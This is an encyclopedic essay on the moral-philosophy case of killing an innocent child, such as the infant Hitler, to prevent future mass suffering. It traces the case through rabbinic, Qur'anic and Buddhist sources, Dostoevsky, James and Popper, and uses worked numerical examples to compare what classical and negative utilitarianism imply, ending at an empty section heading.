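# Killing an innocent child to prevent greater suffering: what suffering-minimising utilitarianism implies

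## The case and the theories it tests

The killing of an innocent child to prevent greater suffering is a problem case in moral philosophy. Critics use it mainly against utilitarianism, the family of theories on which people should always do whatever most improves overall well-being. They describe a child who has done nothing wrong but will grow up to cause enormous suffering unless someone kills the child first. Utilitarianism appears to require the killing, so the critics conclude that the theory is false. The case looks especially damaging to negative utilitarianism, a version on which only suffering counts, because the happy years the child loses then do not count in themselves.

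Most people know the case as "killing baby Hitler", the question whether someone with a time machine should go back and kill Adolf Hitler in infancy. Science-fiction writers were already using the theme during the Second World War. In *I Killed Hitler*, Farley (1941) sent an embittered American painter back to 1899 to murder the ten-year-old Hitler. Jack Williamson's story "Backlash", published a month later, is about attacking an enemy through his past. It never names Hitler, but ITTDB's *Backlash*, an entry in a database of time-travel fiction, credits it with helping the kill-Hitler story grow. In 2015 the New York Times polled its readers on the question. The moral question doesn't depend on the paradoxes of time travel, such as a successful traveller removing the reason for the trip, because a reliable prophecy would raise the same question.

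### The four stipulations

The predicted-harm case is the general form of the problem, without Hitler or the time machine. Four stipulations define it:

- The child is innocent now, and has neither done nor planned anything wrong.
- The prediction is certain. If the child lives, the mass suffering will follow.
- Killing the child will prevent the harm. Nobody else will step in and cause it instead.
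- No milder means will work. Adoption, better schooling and a lifetime under guard would all fail.

Certainty, prevention and the lack of milder means together make the killing the option that leaves the least suffering. The child's innocence does not affect this result, because a sum of suffering does not include what anyone deserves. The case specifies innocence to rule out the usual grounds for killing a person, such as that the person is attacking someone or has committed a terrible crime.

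Farley's story would be a poor test of any theory because two of the stipulations fail in it. First, the killing doesn't stop the war, so nobody could defend it by what it prevented. The mystic who teaches the painter to travel in time warns him that fate will supply another dictator. The painter wrings the boy's neck, returns to the present and finds himself in the chancellery, where his ministers salute him as Führer and he orders an attack on America. Second, milder means were available. The boy treasured the painter's sketches and followed him into the woods for the promise of a painting lesson, but the painter saw that the boy might become the greater artist and resented it.

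Many everyday answers to the baby Hitler question also drop one of its stipulations. Some people reply that Germany would have produced another Hitler, or that a loving home would have changed him. They may be right about the real Hitler, but their replies don't address what to do if neither were true.

### The theories

Knutsson (2017), a philosopher sympathetic to negative utilitarianism, defines both it and its better-known rival, classical utilitarianism. According to negative utilitarianism, an act is right if and only if no available alternative would result in less total suffering. Softer variants give happiness some weight. According to classical utilitarianism, the theory of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, an act is right if and only if no available alternative would result in a greater total of happiness minus suffering.

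Suppose act A would leave 10 units of suffering and 100 of happiness, while act B, the only alternative, would leave 9 units of suffering and no happiness. A is right under classical utilitarianism, because happiness minus suffering is 90 for A and −9 for B. B is right under negative utilitarianism, because it leaves less suffering and happiness doesn't count.

Both definitions compare an act with the available alternatives, so the case has to exclude milder means. If a good foster family would prevent the harm and leave a better total, killing the child would be wrong on either theory. An act that is strictly better than every alternative is the only right act, so a utilitarian who agrees that the killing leaves the best total must regard it as required and sparing the child as wrong.

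These definitions are criteria of rightness. They state the conditions an act must meet to be right, whether or not anybody can check them at the time, and are not methods for making decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* compares such criteria to the laws of physics, which govern the flight of a golf ball although golfers do not calculate forces before a shot. According to *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, utilitarians almost universally advise against calculating in daily life and recommend familiar rules instead, such as "do not kill". That advice does not settle the predicted-harm case. Writing about people with the power to kill everyone on Earth, Knutsson points out that a utilitarian may have excellent reasons to acquire a character that rules out such an act, yet by the utilitarian criterion the act would still be right whenever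 it had the best results. The same reasoning applies to killing the child.

Negative and classical utilitarianism are both forms of consequentialism, the family of views that whether an act is right depends only on the value of outcomes. Consequentialists disagree about what makes an outcome good, and some count knowledge, freedom or fairness in addition to well-being. But they agree that once outcomes are ranked from best to worst, nothing else about the kind of act, or about what anyone did in the past, can change which act is right.

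Deontology is the opposing family of theories. On deontological views, some acts are wrong even when they would bring about the better outcome, and killing an innocent person is the standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) notes that, on the most familiar versions, people may not commit such a wrong even to reduce the number of wrongs of exactly the same kind. This matters here because the child's future victims are innocent too, and there will be many of them. A deontologist who forbids killing the child has to accept their deaths.

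Many deontologists explain the prohibition on killing the child by the child's rights. A right here is a claim that one person has on others. If the child has a right to life, other people owe it to the child not to kill, and a killer wrongs the child in particular, even if everyone else gains. But a theory can appeal to rights without being deontological. A consequentialist could count rights violations among the bad things in an outcome and try to minimise them, which philosophers call a utilitarianism of rights. This view would not save the child, because it would weigh the one violation of killing the child against thousands or millions of others.

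Aggregation means adding up benefits and harms to different people, so that many smaller ones can outweigh one larger one. *Types of Utilitarianism* illustrates it with a choice between saving one life and sparing a large group of people mild headaches. Utilitarians hold that preventing enough headaches, perhaps an extremely large number, matters more than saving the life. Critics of aggregation deny that any number would be enough. The predicted-harm case is harder for these critics than the headache case, because each victim may lose as much as the child would.

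### Actual and expected results

The definitions leave open whether the totals are those an act actually produces or those a person could reasonably expect beforehand. An act is right on the first reading if it turns out best, and on the second if its possible outcomes, weighted by probability, have the best average.

Reducing Suffering's *Instrumental Judgment and Expectational Consequentialism* gives the example of a doctor choosing between two procedures. One is certain to cause 10 minutes of pain. The other has a 90 per cent chance of causing none and a 10 per cent chance of causing 20 minutes. The expected pain of the riskier procedure is 0.1 × 20 = 2 minutes, so a doctor who wants to minimise suffering should choose it. If the patient is unlucky and suffers for the full 20 minutes, the doctor's choice was still right judged by its expected results, but wrong judged by its actual results,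 because the other procedure would have caused only 10 minutes of pain.

A reckless decision can also turn out well. In a case from *Types of Utilitarianism*, a doctor treats a chronic runny nose with a remedy that has a 1 per cent chance of success and otherwise kills the patient, who happens to recover. Judged by actual results, the doctor acted rightly. The chapter proposes keeping both standards, calling an option "objectively right" if it is in fact best and "subjectively right" if it is the best bet on the evidence.

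J. J. C. Smart, a leading defender of utilitarianism, brought Hitler into this discussion in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956). He imagined someone who sees a man drowning in a river near Berchtesgaden in 1938 and dives in to rescue him. A utilitarian with time to think would estimate the probability that the man, who has a black forelock and moustache, was Hitler and, if it was high enough, leave him to drown. The rescuer has no time and acts on instinct. Smart concludes that saving Hitler was wrong, but that a utilitarian should still praise the rescuer, because praise strengthens a disposition that usually does good. The example is much easier to accept than the predicted-harm case, because Hitler was not innocent in 1938 and leaving a man to drown is not the same as killing him. It does show that a utilitarian can call an act wrong without blaming the person who did it, and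 the same distinction would apply to someone who spared the child.

With an ordinary child, the two standards can give opposite answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a parent who tortures and kills his children. Perhaps they would have become mass murderers, but they were at least as likely to cure serious diseases, and much more likely to lead normal lives. Judged by expected results, the parent clearly acted wrongly. Judged by actual results, the killing could have been right by accident if one of the children would have become a mass murderer, although nobody had any reason to think so.

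The case stipulates that the outcome is certain, so its expected value equals its actual value, and utilitarians of both kinds must give the same answer. Their answers can differ again when the prediction is less than certain, as every real prediction about a child's adult life is.

### Four questions in one case

Debates about baby Hitler often involve several questions at once. One is whether a given theory implies that the killing is right. The answer is deduced from the theory and the facts of the case, so someone who finds it appalling can still agree that it follows. Negative utilitarianism implies that the killing is right if the harm it prevents is greater than the pain, grief and fear it would cause. For classical utilitarianism, the harm prevented must also outweigh the happiness lost, which mass suffering easily would.

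Utilitarianism's answer to the case does not refute the theory without further argument. *The Rights Objection*, which discusses doctors who might kill a patient named Chuck, notes that people often take such an implication to show that utilitarianism must be wrong. But as the same textbook's *Introduction* to moral method explains, a philosopher who meets an apparent counterexample has to weigh the intuition about the case against the plausibility of the principle, and may reject either. A utilitarian can therefore concede the implication and keep the theory. *Objections to Utilitarianism* describes how a utilitarian might trace the intuition to an unreliable process, argue that rival theories have implications at least as hard to accept, or simply accept the verdict. The intuition against killing children is about as strong as moral intuitions get. But people acquired it in a world where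 nobody knows for certain what a child will do, and philosophers can reasonably disagree about how far to trust it in a case that depends on such knowledge.

The child's innocence is also open to question. Some people feel that the infant Hitler is already, in some sense, the man who will order the murders, so killing him is closer to self-defence or early punishment than to murdering a bystander. If they are right, a defender of rights could approve of the killing without adding up harms and benefits, and the case would no longer divide consequentialists from deontologists. Otherwise, the child has the same claim to life as any other.

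Aggregation, or adding up harms to different people, cannot be the only source of the verdict that the child must die. In a variant of the case, the child will grow up to torture one person for years, but is an orphan whom nobody will mourn and whose death would be painless. Negative utilitarianism still implies that the child must die, because a painless death involves less suffering than years of torture. Aggregation may, however, explain why numbers make such a difference to people's reactions, and why someone who would never kill the child to save one victim begins to hesitate when the victims number in the millions.

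## Early versions, from scripture to 1891

The idea of killing someone for crimes they have not yet committed is much older than utilitarianism. Jewish, Muslim and Buddhist texts all contain versions of it, though none meets every condition of the predicted-harm case. In two nineteenth-century cases, by Fyodor Dostoevsky and William James, the victim threatens nobody and suffers so that other people can be happy.

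### The rebellious son

Under Deuteronomy 21:18–21, the parents of a defiant son, a glutton and drunkard who ignores their discipline, bring him before the elders, and the men of the town stone him to death. The rabbis asked why so small an offence carried so heavy a penalty. Their answer, in Mishnah Sanhedrin 8:5, is that a court judges the son by what he will become, so that he dies innocent and not guilty. The Mishnah is a collection of Jewish oral law from around 200 CE, and Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, includes this passage in its selection of sources *Judaism and Precognition*.

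The Babylonian Talmud, a later commentary on the Mishnah, describes that end. In Sefaria's translation of Sanhedrin 72a, Rabbi Yosei HaGelili asks whether a court should stone a boy just for eating some meat and drinking half a log of Italian wine. He answers that the boy will squander his father's property, fail to find the pleasures he is used to, and go out to the crossroads to rob people. He adds that the death of the wicked benefits both them and the world. According to Sefaria's commentary on the mishnah, the son benefits because dying before he commits a serious crime spares him punishment for it in the world to come.

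That benefit makes the rabbis' problem easier than the utilitarian's. A utilitarian who kills a child to save strangers imposes a loss on the child for the sake of others. If there is such an afterlife, the rebellious son gains from his death, so his interests align with society's.

The son is also less innocent than the child in the predicted-harm case. He has stolen from his father, judges have warned and flogged him, and he has offended again. In Sanhedrin 68b (also in Sefaria), the rabbis ask why boys under thirteen are exempt if the son dies for what he will become and not for a sin he has already committed. Rav Yehuda, citing his teacher Rav, replies that Deuteronomy's wording refers to a son who is close to a man's strength. He gives no moral reason for sparing younger boys, and it is hard to see how future crimes could provide one, since a younger boy may commit just as many.

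Under the next rule in the chapter, a court also judges a burglar by his end. A householder may kill a man who tunnels into the house because, as the fourth-century rabbi Rava explained, the burglar expects the owner to resist and has come prepared to kill him. The Talmud preserves two standards of certainty. Under one, the householder may kill only if it is as clear as the sun that the burglar means to kill him. Under the other, he may kill unless it is equally clear that the burglar means him no harm. Killing the burglar is much closer to ordinary self-defence than killing the son is, because the burglar has already broken in.

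Some rabbis interpreted the law of the rebellious son so narrowly that nobody could apply it. Rabbi Yehuda required the boy's parents to be alike in voice, appearance and height. In the Posen Library's *Bavli Sanhedrin*, Rabbi Shimon asks whether parents would really take a boy out to be stoned for eating meat and drinking wine, and concludes that there has never been such a son and never will be. He says the law exists so that people can study it and receive a reward. Rabbi Yonatan disagreed, saying he had seen such a son and sat on his grave. My Jewish Learning's *Sanhedrin 71* adds that Rabbi Yehuda was in the minority, and that most rabbis required only that the parents agree.

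One later commentary, in Sefaria's *I Sat on His Grave*, reads Rabbi Shimon as accepting that how the boy will end up justifies his death. But his parents cannot know this future. They will always believe he will mend his ways, so they will take pity on him and never bring him to court. On this reading, the law is just, but no human being is ever certain enough to use it.

### Ishmael

The rabbis drew the opposite lesson from Genesis 21. Abraham has sent away his son Ishmael and the boy's mother, Hagar, and they run out of water in the desert. God hears the boy's voice "where he is" and shows Hagar a well. In Sefaria's *30 Rosh Hashana 16b*, Rabbi Yitzhak infers from this phrase that God judges people only by their deeds at the time, not by what they will do later.

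A dialogue in Genesis Rabbah, a collection of rabbinic interpretation, makes the conflict explicit. The angels protest that God is providing a well for Ishmael, who will one day kill God's own children with thirst. God asks what Ishmael is at this moment. They answer that he is righteous, and God replies that he judges people only as they are at the moment. Jonathan Sacks, a former British chief rabbi, quotes the dialogue in an essay published by the Rabbi Sacks Legacy.

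The angels want God to withhold the water and let Ishmael die, which is less than killing him and closer to Smart's example of leaving Hitler to drown. God refuses even this, though he does not doubt the prediction. In a passage of the Jerusalem Talmud on hebrewbible.app's *Talmud do Rodzaju 21:74*, Rabbi Hananiah asks whether God does not see what is going to happen. The answer repeats the principle that God judges a person only according to his present state.

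Sacks's reason for sparing the innocent differs from the one God gives the angels. He likens Rabbi Yosei to Bentham, who justified punishment by its good effects, and Rabbi Shimon to Immanuel Kant, who justified it by the wrong already done. Sacks sides with Rabbi Shimon because people are free. Even a hardened criminal can repent, so nobody can be certain that a delinquent will grow into a murderer. This is a good objection to real predictions, but it doesn't apply to a case that stipulates certainty.

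In *Judged Based on his Future*, Rabbi Tubi argues that the rulings on the rebellious son and Ishmael can both be right, by analogy with a rule about ink. Scribes must write a Torah scroll in black. If the writing fades to red years later, the scroll remains valid, but if the scribe used ink that naturally turns red, the scroll is invalid from the start, even while the letters are still black. Tubi compares the rebellious son to the ink that is bound to turn, because his robberies will grow out of a fault he already has. Ishmael had no such fault, and it was his descendants who would kill people by thirst.

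By Tubi's test, the child in the predicted-harm case probably belongs with Ishmael, because an infant has no bad habits that could lead to the crimes. Someone who believed the child was born with a murderous character might disagree. Being certain that the child will commit the crimes doesn't settle the matter, because they could result from things that haven't happened to the child yet.

A reader of Yeshiva.co, a website where rabbis answer questions, asked whether Jewish law would permit a time traveller who knew for certain what Hitler would do to kill him as a child. The rabbi said no and accepted Ishmael as proof. He explained that the rebellious son is "a principle and not practical Halacha", or religious law. But he added that in extreme cases a court or a king may decree a death penalty that ordinary law does not allow. He did not say whether the young Hitler might be such a case.

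### Khidr and the boy

In the Qur'an, the killing takes place. Boyraz (2024) retells the story from sura 18 in *Mûsâ-Hızır Kıssasında Çocuğun Öldürülüşünün Merhamet Bağlamında Değerlendirilmesi*, a Turkish study of the episode. Moses asks to travel with a servant of God, whom Muslim tradition calls Khidr, to learn from him. Khidr agrees on condition that Moses asks no questions. Khidr makes a hole in a boat, and Moses protests. Then they meet a boy, and Khidr kills him. Moses objects that Khidr has killed an innocent soul who had killed nobody (18:74).

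Khidr explains his actions when they part. The boat belonged to poor people, and a king was seizing every sound boat, so the damage saved it for its owners. The boy's parents were believers, and Khidr feared that their son would drive them into rebellion and unbelief (18:80–81). He wanted God to give them a purer and more merciful child instead. He says he did none of this of his own accord.

Tavakkoli (2020), in *Killing Out of Compassion*, groups the defences that Muslim commentators have given of the killing. Some deny that the boy was innocent. They point out that the Arabic word *ghulam* can refer to an adult, and conclude that he was a grown unbeliever whom it was permissible to kill. Tavakkoli objects that Khidr describes the boy's sin as one he would commit in the future. Other commentators accept that the killing was preventive. According to Jawadi Amuli, the boy would have become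 an unbeliever and misled his parents, and all three would have suffered divine punishment, so God ended his life out of compassion.

Here too the victim is supposed to gain. *al-Khidr's actions in the Qur'an*, a Shi'i reply to a reader who asked whether God had punished the boy before his crime, lists benefits for everyone involved, including Khidr. It says that the boy escaped punishment for the sins he would have committed had he lived, and that his parents kept their faith and had a daughter, from whose line seventy prophets came. The reply also says he was already an unbeliever at heart, which would make him a poor example of an innocent child.

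None of these commentators concluded that other people may do what Khidr did. One reason is that Khidr acted at God's command. The theologian al-Maturidi, whose view Boyraz reports, held that nobody therefore needs to know why the boy was killed. The Shi'i reply adds that life is a gift from God to which no one is entitled, so God may end it when he chooses. Human beings have no such authority over one another.

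Another reason is that ordinary people lack Khidr's knowledge. This reason appears in *Hadith 1812* of Sahih Muslim, one of the most authoritative Sunni collections of reports about Muhammad. The hadith records part of a letter in which Muhammad's cousin Ibn Abbas replied to a man named Najda. Ibn Abbas wrote that Muhammad did not kill children, and that Najda must not kill them either unless he could know what Khidr had known about the boy, or could tell which children would grow up to be believers. Ibn Abbas presumably meant this as a condition that nobody could meet.

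In the predicted-harm case, the killer knows what the child will do, just as Khidr did, so ignorance is no longer a reason to hold back. The argument from authority is unaffected, because knowing what Khidr knew does not give a person God's rights over human life. Deontologists who do not appeal to God need some other explanation of why the killer may not act on that knowledge.

The modern commentator Tabataba'i argued from the grammar of 18:74 that the story is about Moses's protest, because the killing is in a subordinate clause and the protest is in the main one. Tavakkoli suggests that this emphasis on Moses helps to explain why Khidr's method never became a rule for Muslim rulers or a norm for ordinary believers.

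### The ship's captain

Buddhists were more willing to treat a killing of this kind as a precedent. Their best-known example comes from the *Skill in Means Sutra*, a Mahayana Buddhist scripture that Tavakkoli quotes at length. A captain named Great Compassionate is at sea with five hundred merchants when ocean deities warn him in a dream that a robber on board plans to kill them all. The merchants are bodhisattvas, people on the way to becoming Buddhas, and murdering them would condemn the robber to burn in hell for as long as it takes each of them to reach full awakening, one after another.

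The captain thinks for seven days and finds no other way to stop the robber. If he told the merchants, they would kill the robber in anger and go to hell. He expects to burn in hell too if he does the killing, but he stabs the robber with a spear anyway. The robber is reborn in a paradise. The captain is the Buddha in an earlier life, and his compassion shortens his cycle of rebirths by a hundred thousand aeons.

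This story is very close to the predicted-harm case on certainty, prevention and the lack of milder means, but it differs on innocence. Tavakkoli describes the victims of both Khidr and the captain as innocent, but the robber is an adult who has come aboard to attack the merchants and already intends to kill them. He is innocent only in that he has not attacked yet. Tavakkoli also observes that the captain worries less about the merchants' lives than about what the crime would do to the robber. The story therefore doesn't depend on five hundred lives outweighing one.

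The philosopher Asanga turned the story into a rule. According to Tavakkoli, a bodhisattva who sees a robber about to murder hundreds of holy people may kill him, if the bodhisattva acts only out of mercy and would rather go to hell than let the robber go there. In such a case there is "no fault, but a spread of much merit". The rule applies to someone about to commit the crime, so it would not obviously cover an infant who is decades away from it.

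Other Buddhists doubt that anybody could satisfy the condition about motive. Rupert Gethin, a scholar of early Buddhism, argues that in early Buddhist psychology the intention to kill always involves some hatred or aversion, so no killing can be entirely blameless. Damien Keown, another scholar, rejects that argument. The present Dalai Lama has cited the captain to justify killing in exceptional cases, while warning that it is generally better avoided because bad motives may creep in. Gethin and the Dalai Lama both worry about the killer's state of mind, whereas a defender of rights would start from what the killer owes the victim.

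### Happiness at the price of one innocent

In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan Karamazov tells his devout brother Alyosha about adults who torture children, including a general who set his hounds on an eight-year-old serf boy for hurting a dog's paw. Ivan then describes an imaginary case with no villain, present or future. Alyosha is designing a world in which people will at last be happy and at peace, but he can complete it only by torturing one small child to death. Ivan asks whether he would agree to be the architect. Alyosha says that he would not, and that he cannot believe the people in that world would accept their happiness on such terms.

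Ivan is attacking the religious belief that some final harmony will make up for the suffering of children, and he would refuse the harmony if it required that suffering. But his question applies equally to any theory on which a large enough benefit to others can justify torturing a child. Alyosha says he would not consent to the infant's torture, but when Ivan asks whether the general should be shot, he murmurs yes, then calls his own answer absurd. The child in the predicted-harm case is expected to do grave harm, as the general did, but is now as innocent as the infant, so the case gives grounds for both of Alyosha's reactions.

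James gave a shorter version in "The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life" (1891). He imagined that millions of people could be permanently happy on condition that one "lost soul on the far-off edge of things" led a life of lonely torture. He thought people might feel an impulse to take the offer, but would immediately feel how hideous it would be to enjoy happiness obtained this way.

He was making a point about psychology. Bentham and Mill had traced moral feelings to their association with pleasure and relief from pain, and James thought this feeling could not have arisen that way. He did not present the case as a refutation of maximising theories. Later in the same essay he proposed that ethics should aim to satisfy as many demands as possible, which is close to utilitarianism.

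Ivan's infant and James's lost soul endanger nobody. Other people's happiness depends on these victims' suffering, and would be lost if the victims had never existed. The future victims in the predicted-harm case would lose nothing if the child had never existed. Killing the child removes a danger to them, whereas torturing the infant uses it for other people's benefit. Many people find it worse to use someone than to stop someone, so the killing is easier to defend than Ivan's bargain. It is still not ordinary defence, because the child, unlike the burglar or the robber, has neither started nor planned an attack. Philosophers took up the question of whether future crimes could make the child liable to attack now a century later. For a utilitarian, it makes no difference in itself whether the victim is a source of danger or benefit, as long as the totals are the same.

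The kind of gain also matters. If Alyosha refuses to build his world, people miss out on some happiness, whereas if someone spares the child in the predicted-harm case, people suffer terribly. Each of them has as strong a complaint as the child would have about being killed. That may be why it is easier to refuse Ivan's bargain than to refuse to kill the child.

Classical and negative utilitarians can disagree about a bargain that produces happiness, though not about one that prevents mass suffering. Suppose that the lost soul would endure 1,000 units of suffering, that a million people would each gain 10 units of happiness, and that without the bargain nobody would suffer or be happy. Classical utilitarianism requires the bargain because 10,000,000 minus 1,000 is far more than zero, but negative utilitarianism forbids it because it adds 1,000 units of suffering.

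Negative utilitarianism easily loses this advantage. A bargain that makes people permanently happy would presumably also spare them the ordinary pains of life. If each of the million would otherwise suffer just one unit, the torture causes 1,000 units of suffering and prevents 1,000,000, so negative utilitarianism requires it too.

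## Minimising suffering becomes a theory, and what it implies for the child (from 1945)

Karl Popper supplied the formula for negative utilitarianism, though he did not hold the theory. R. N. Smart named it in a short article attacking it, in which he objected that it would require a ruler to kill everyone on Earth. He also applied the theory to the killing of children, including children who will never hurt anybody.

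### Popper's formula

The Austrian philosopher Karl Popper was teaching in New Zealand when he began *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), a study of totalitarianism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he called this work his "war effort". In the book's notes, he proposed that the aim should be "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" instead of the greatest happiness. He argued that a suffering person makes a direct appeal for help, while there is no comparable call to make a contented man happier. He also denied that one man's pleasure can outweigh another man's pain.

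Popper listed the formula with two other principles, tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny, and he wanted governments to act on it. He thought public policy should address pain and injustice, while happiness should be left mainly to private initiative. In that context, the formula gives a minister a reason to fund hospitals before opera houses, but it does not require the minister to kill anyone whose death would reduce total suffering.

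Philosophers still disagree about how broadly Popper meant the formula to apply. Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013) says that Popper meant it as one of three rules of thumb for policy, not as a criterion of right action. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* objects that Popper called the fight against suffering a duty and counted his principles among the most important in ethics. Both agree that he was not a negative utilitarian.

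Popper's remark about pleasure and pain would rule out James's bargain, in which one person is tortured so that millions can be happy. It does not rule out killing the child in the predicted-harm case, because the killer is weighing a death and some grief against other people's pain, not against anyone's pleasure.

### Hedenius argues against himself

Ten years later, the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius examined where his own priority on suffering could lead. Petersson (2009), in *Ingemar Hedenius moralfilosofi*, describes him as a consequentialist who counted knowledge, friendship, love and beauty as goods alongside pleasure. In *Fyra dygder* ("Four Virtues", 1955), Hedenius wrote that the rule against murder is only approximately right, because it cannot allow for the rare situations in which refraining from murder has worse effects than committing it. The predicted-harm case is one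 such situation.

In the same book he proposed that some evils are so great that no amount of good can make up for them. His examples include war, extreme poverty and a child tormented to death. Because such things happen on a large scale, he concluded that human life as a whole is bad, however much some people enjoy theirs. He also thought that a universe without people would be neither good nor bad, so it followed that anyone able to kill all of mankind very quickly ought to do so. Speed mattered because a slow killing might cause more suffering than it prevented.

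Hedenius could hardly imagine anything more absurd than a duty to blow up himself, his family and everyone else. He rejected the view that life is sacred and may never be taken, because he thought it would have been good if someone had murdered Hitler and so saved many other lives. To avoid such a duty, he instead gave up the idea that good and evil count equally whenever they occur, and argued that past suffering should count for much less than present suffering. He concluded that each generation will then judge life from its own position, and that none has the right to make its verdict final by ending the human race.

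This solution does not protect the child. The predicted suffering lies in the future, so discounting the past leaves it at full weight, and killing one child does not stop later generations from judging life as they please. Hedenius did not stay satisfied with the solution. In 1982 he admitted that the murder of mankind was an absurd idea and that it followed from the pessimism he still thought correct.

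### The benevolent world-exploder

English-speaking philosophers know the argument from R. N. Smart's two-page paper *Negative Utilitarianism*, published in the journal *Mind* in 1958. His brother, J. J. C. Smart, had published the example of Hitler drowning near Berchtesgaden two years earlier.

R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would certainly reduce suffering. Negative utilitarianism therefore requires the ruler to use it. Smart thought people would rightly call this act wicked, and that a utilitarian who counts happiness could explain why, since many of the lives destroyed would have been happy.

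Smart expected Popper's defenders to answer that a "benevolent world-exploder" is a tyrant, and that Popper had a separate principle against tyranny. He replied that tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, which it could not do if everyone were dead. Even if the principle did not depend on the misery tyranny causes, he argued, anyone who took minimising suffering seriously would have to override it.

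Smart also applied negative utilitarianism to single killings. On this theory a painless death benefits the victim, who escapes all future pain. Relatives would grieve, but he thought a consistent negative utilitarian should call their grief irrational and tell them to be glad. If unregulated murder threatened to cause social chaos, the state could license killings. He listed "painless child-murder, like the humane disposal of unwanted kittens" among the killings such a system might allow. The death need not be painless, because a lifetime of toothache and illness usually involves far more suffering than a stab in the back.

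### The child with and without the prediction

Invented numbers show how the two theories differ. Suppose that the child's death would be painless but cause 50 units of grief. If the child lives, they will experience 1,000 units of happiness and 300 of suffering, and their crimes will cause another 1,000,000 units of suffering. An ordinary child would experience the same happiness and suffering, and their painless death would cause the same grief, but they would never commit the crimes. Assume that neither child affects anyone else's well-being in any other way.

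| Choice | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare the child in the predicted-harm case | 1,000 | 1,000,300 | −999,300 |
| Kill the child in the predicted-harm case | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| Spare the ordinary child | 1,000 | 300 | +700 |
| Kill the ordinary child | 0 | 50 | −50 |

In the predicted-harm case, negative and classical utilitarianism both require killing the child. Negative utilitarianism requires it because killing leaves 50 units of suffering instead of 1,000,300, and classical utilitarianism because a net total of −50 is better than −999,300.

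Classical utilitarianism forbids killing the ordinary child, since +700 is better than −50, but negative utilitarianism still requires it, because 50 units of suffering are fewer than 300. The negative utilitarian verdict therefore doesn't depend on the predicted crimes. They greatly increase the suffering that the killing would prevent, but the child's own future toothaches and disappointments are enough to require it.

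Classical utilitarianism requires the killing only if the predicted harm exceeds 750 units, the 700 that the child's life is worth plus the 50 of grief. Negative utilitarianism requires it even if no harm is predicted. It would forbid killing the ordinary child if the grief exceeded 300 units, or if the child would grow up to relieve more than 250 units of other people's suffering.

The predicted-harm case is thus a poor objection to negative utilitarianism in particular, because anyone who rejects the theory because it implies killing that child should reject classical utilitarianism too. The case of the ordinary child better shows what follows from ignoring happiness.

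### Letting happiness count a little

Ord sorts negative theories by how much happiness counts in them. The mildest give suffering extra weight. If each unit of suffering counts double, sparing the ordinary child is worth 1,000 − 600 = 400 and killing the child is worth −100, so the theory favours sparing the child. At a weight of four, both options come to −200. At a weight of ten, sparing comes to −2,000 and killing to −500, so the theory favours killing. In the predicted-harm case, classical utilitarianism already favours killing the child, and any extra weight on suffering only strengthens the case for it.

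Ord doubts that such weights make sense. He argues that happiness and suffering have no natural common unit, and that if a unit is defined by its moral importance, one unit of suffering cannot matter more than one of happiness. The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that the units could measure how intense an experience feels. A person could then consistently hold that pain of a given intensity is worse than pleasure of the same intensity is good. This answers the charge of incoherence, but it assumes that people can compare the intensity of pain with that of pleasure. Classical utilitarians have to assume this too.

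In another version, happiness only breaks ties, so the happier of two outcomes is better if they contain equal suffering. This hardly helps the ordinary child, because 50 and 300 are not equal. The child's happiness would save them only if the grief came to exactly 300 units.

### Suffering that no happiness can outweigh

On a third version, happiness can outweigh ordinary suffering but not suffering beyond a certain threshold of severity. Whether to kill the ordinary child then depends on what the 300 units of suffering consist of. If they are colds, quarrels and a broken arm, 1,000 units of happiness can outweigh them and the child lives. If they include a month of agony beyond the threshold, a consequentialist who holds this view must kill the child painlessly, even if the rest of the life would be wonderful. In the predicted-harm case, the mass suffering will almost certainly include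 torture beyond the threshold, so the consequentialist must again kill the child.

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives a threshold of this kind from premises that many people accept. The argument is about adding whole lives to a population. The first premise is that some number of lives of unbroken agony would be worse than any number of mildly bad lives, which are only just not worth living. The second is that enough mildly bad lives can outweigh any group of good ones. Mogensen also assumes that any two populations can be ranked, that the rankings are transitive, and that people who are equally well off in both populations don't affect the ranking.

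He first shows that a single tortured life is worse than any number of mildly bad ones. Suppose it were no worse than 1,000 of them. Then two tortured lives would be no worse than 2,000 mildly bad lives, and so on. For any number of tortured lives, some number of mildly bad lives would be at least as bad, which contradicts the premise that enough tortured lives are worse than any number of mildly bad ones. The same reasoning works for any number in place of 1,000.

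By the other premise, some number of mildly bad lives, perhaps a trillion, would outweigh a billion blissful lives added to the world. A single tortured life is worse than that trillion, so it also outweighs the billion blissful lives. The same reasoning applies to any number of blissful lives, so no amount of bliss for other people can make up for one tortured life.

Mogensen does not endorse this conclusion. Its most serious problem is that it seems to make human extinction desirable. The ways of avoiding it are also unattractive. One could accept that a vast number of mildly bad lives would be worse than ten billion people in lifelong agony, or say that some lives are so good that they justify adding any number of mildly bad ones. Giving up the assumption that all populations can be ranked helps very little, because a similar conclusion follows without it.

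Two features of the argument limit what it implies for the child. Its threshold applies to a person's life as a whole, so a victim who had sixty good years before the crimes might not fall below it. It is also only a theory about which outcomes are better. A consequentialist who accepts it has to endorse killing the child, but others can agree that sparing the child leads to the worse outcome and still believe that the killing is wrong.

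The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld thinks that James's lost soul supports a threshold, because people refuse the bargain however many would benefit. Mogensen tests this on Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973), in which a city's happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a cellar. Some citizens leave when they learn of it. Leaving does not reduce the child's suffering, so Mogensen explains their choice as a refusal to be complicit in a wrong. He then imagines the child in a distant country, where her misery does nothing for the city but rescuing her would destroy its happiness. In this case, he no longer feels that the city's happiness is too little to justify leaving her there. If he is right, people's horror at these bargains comes from the child being used, and it gives little support to theories that rank suffering above happiness.

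### Frustrated preferences

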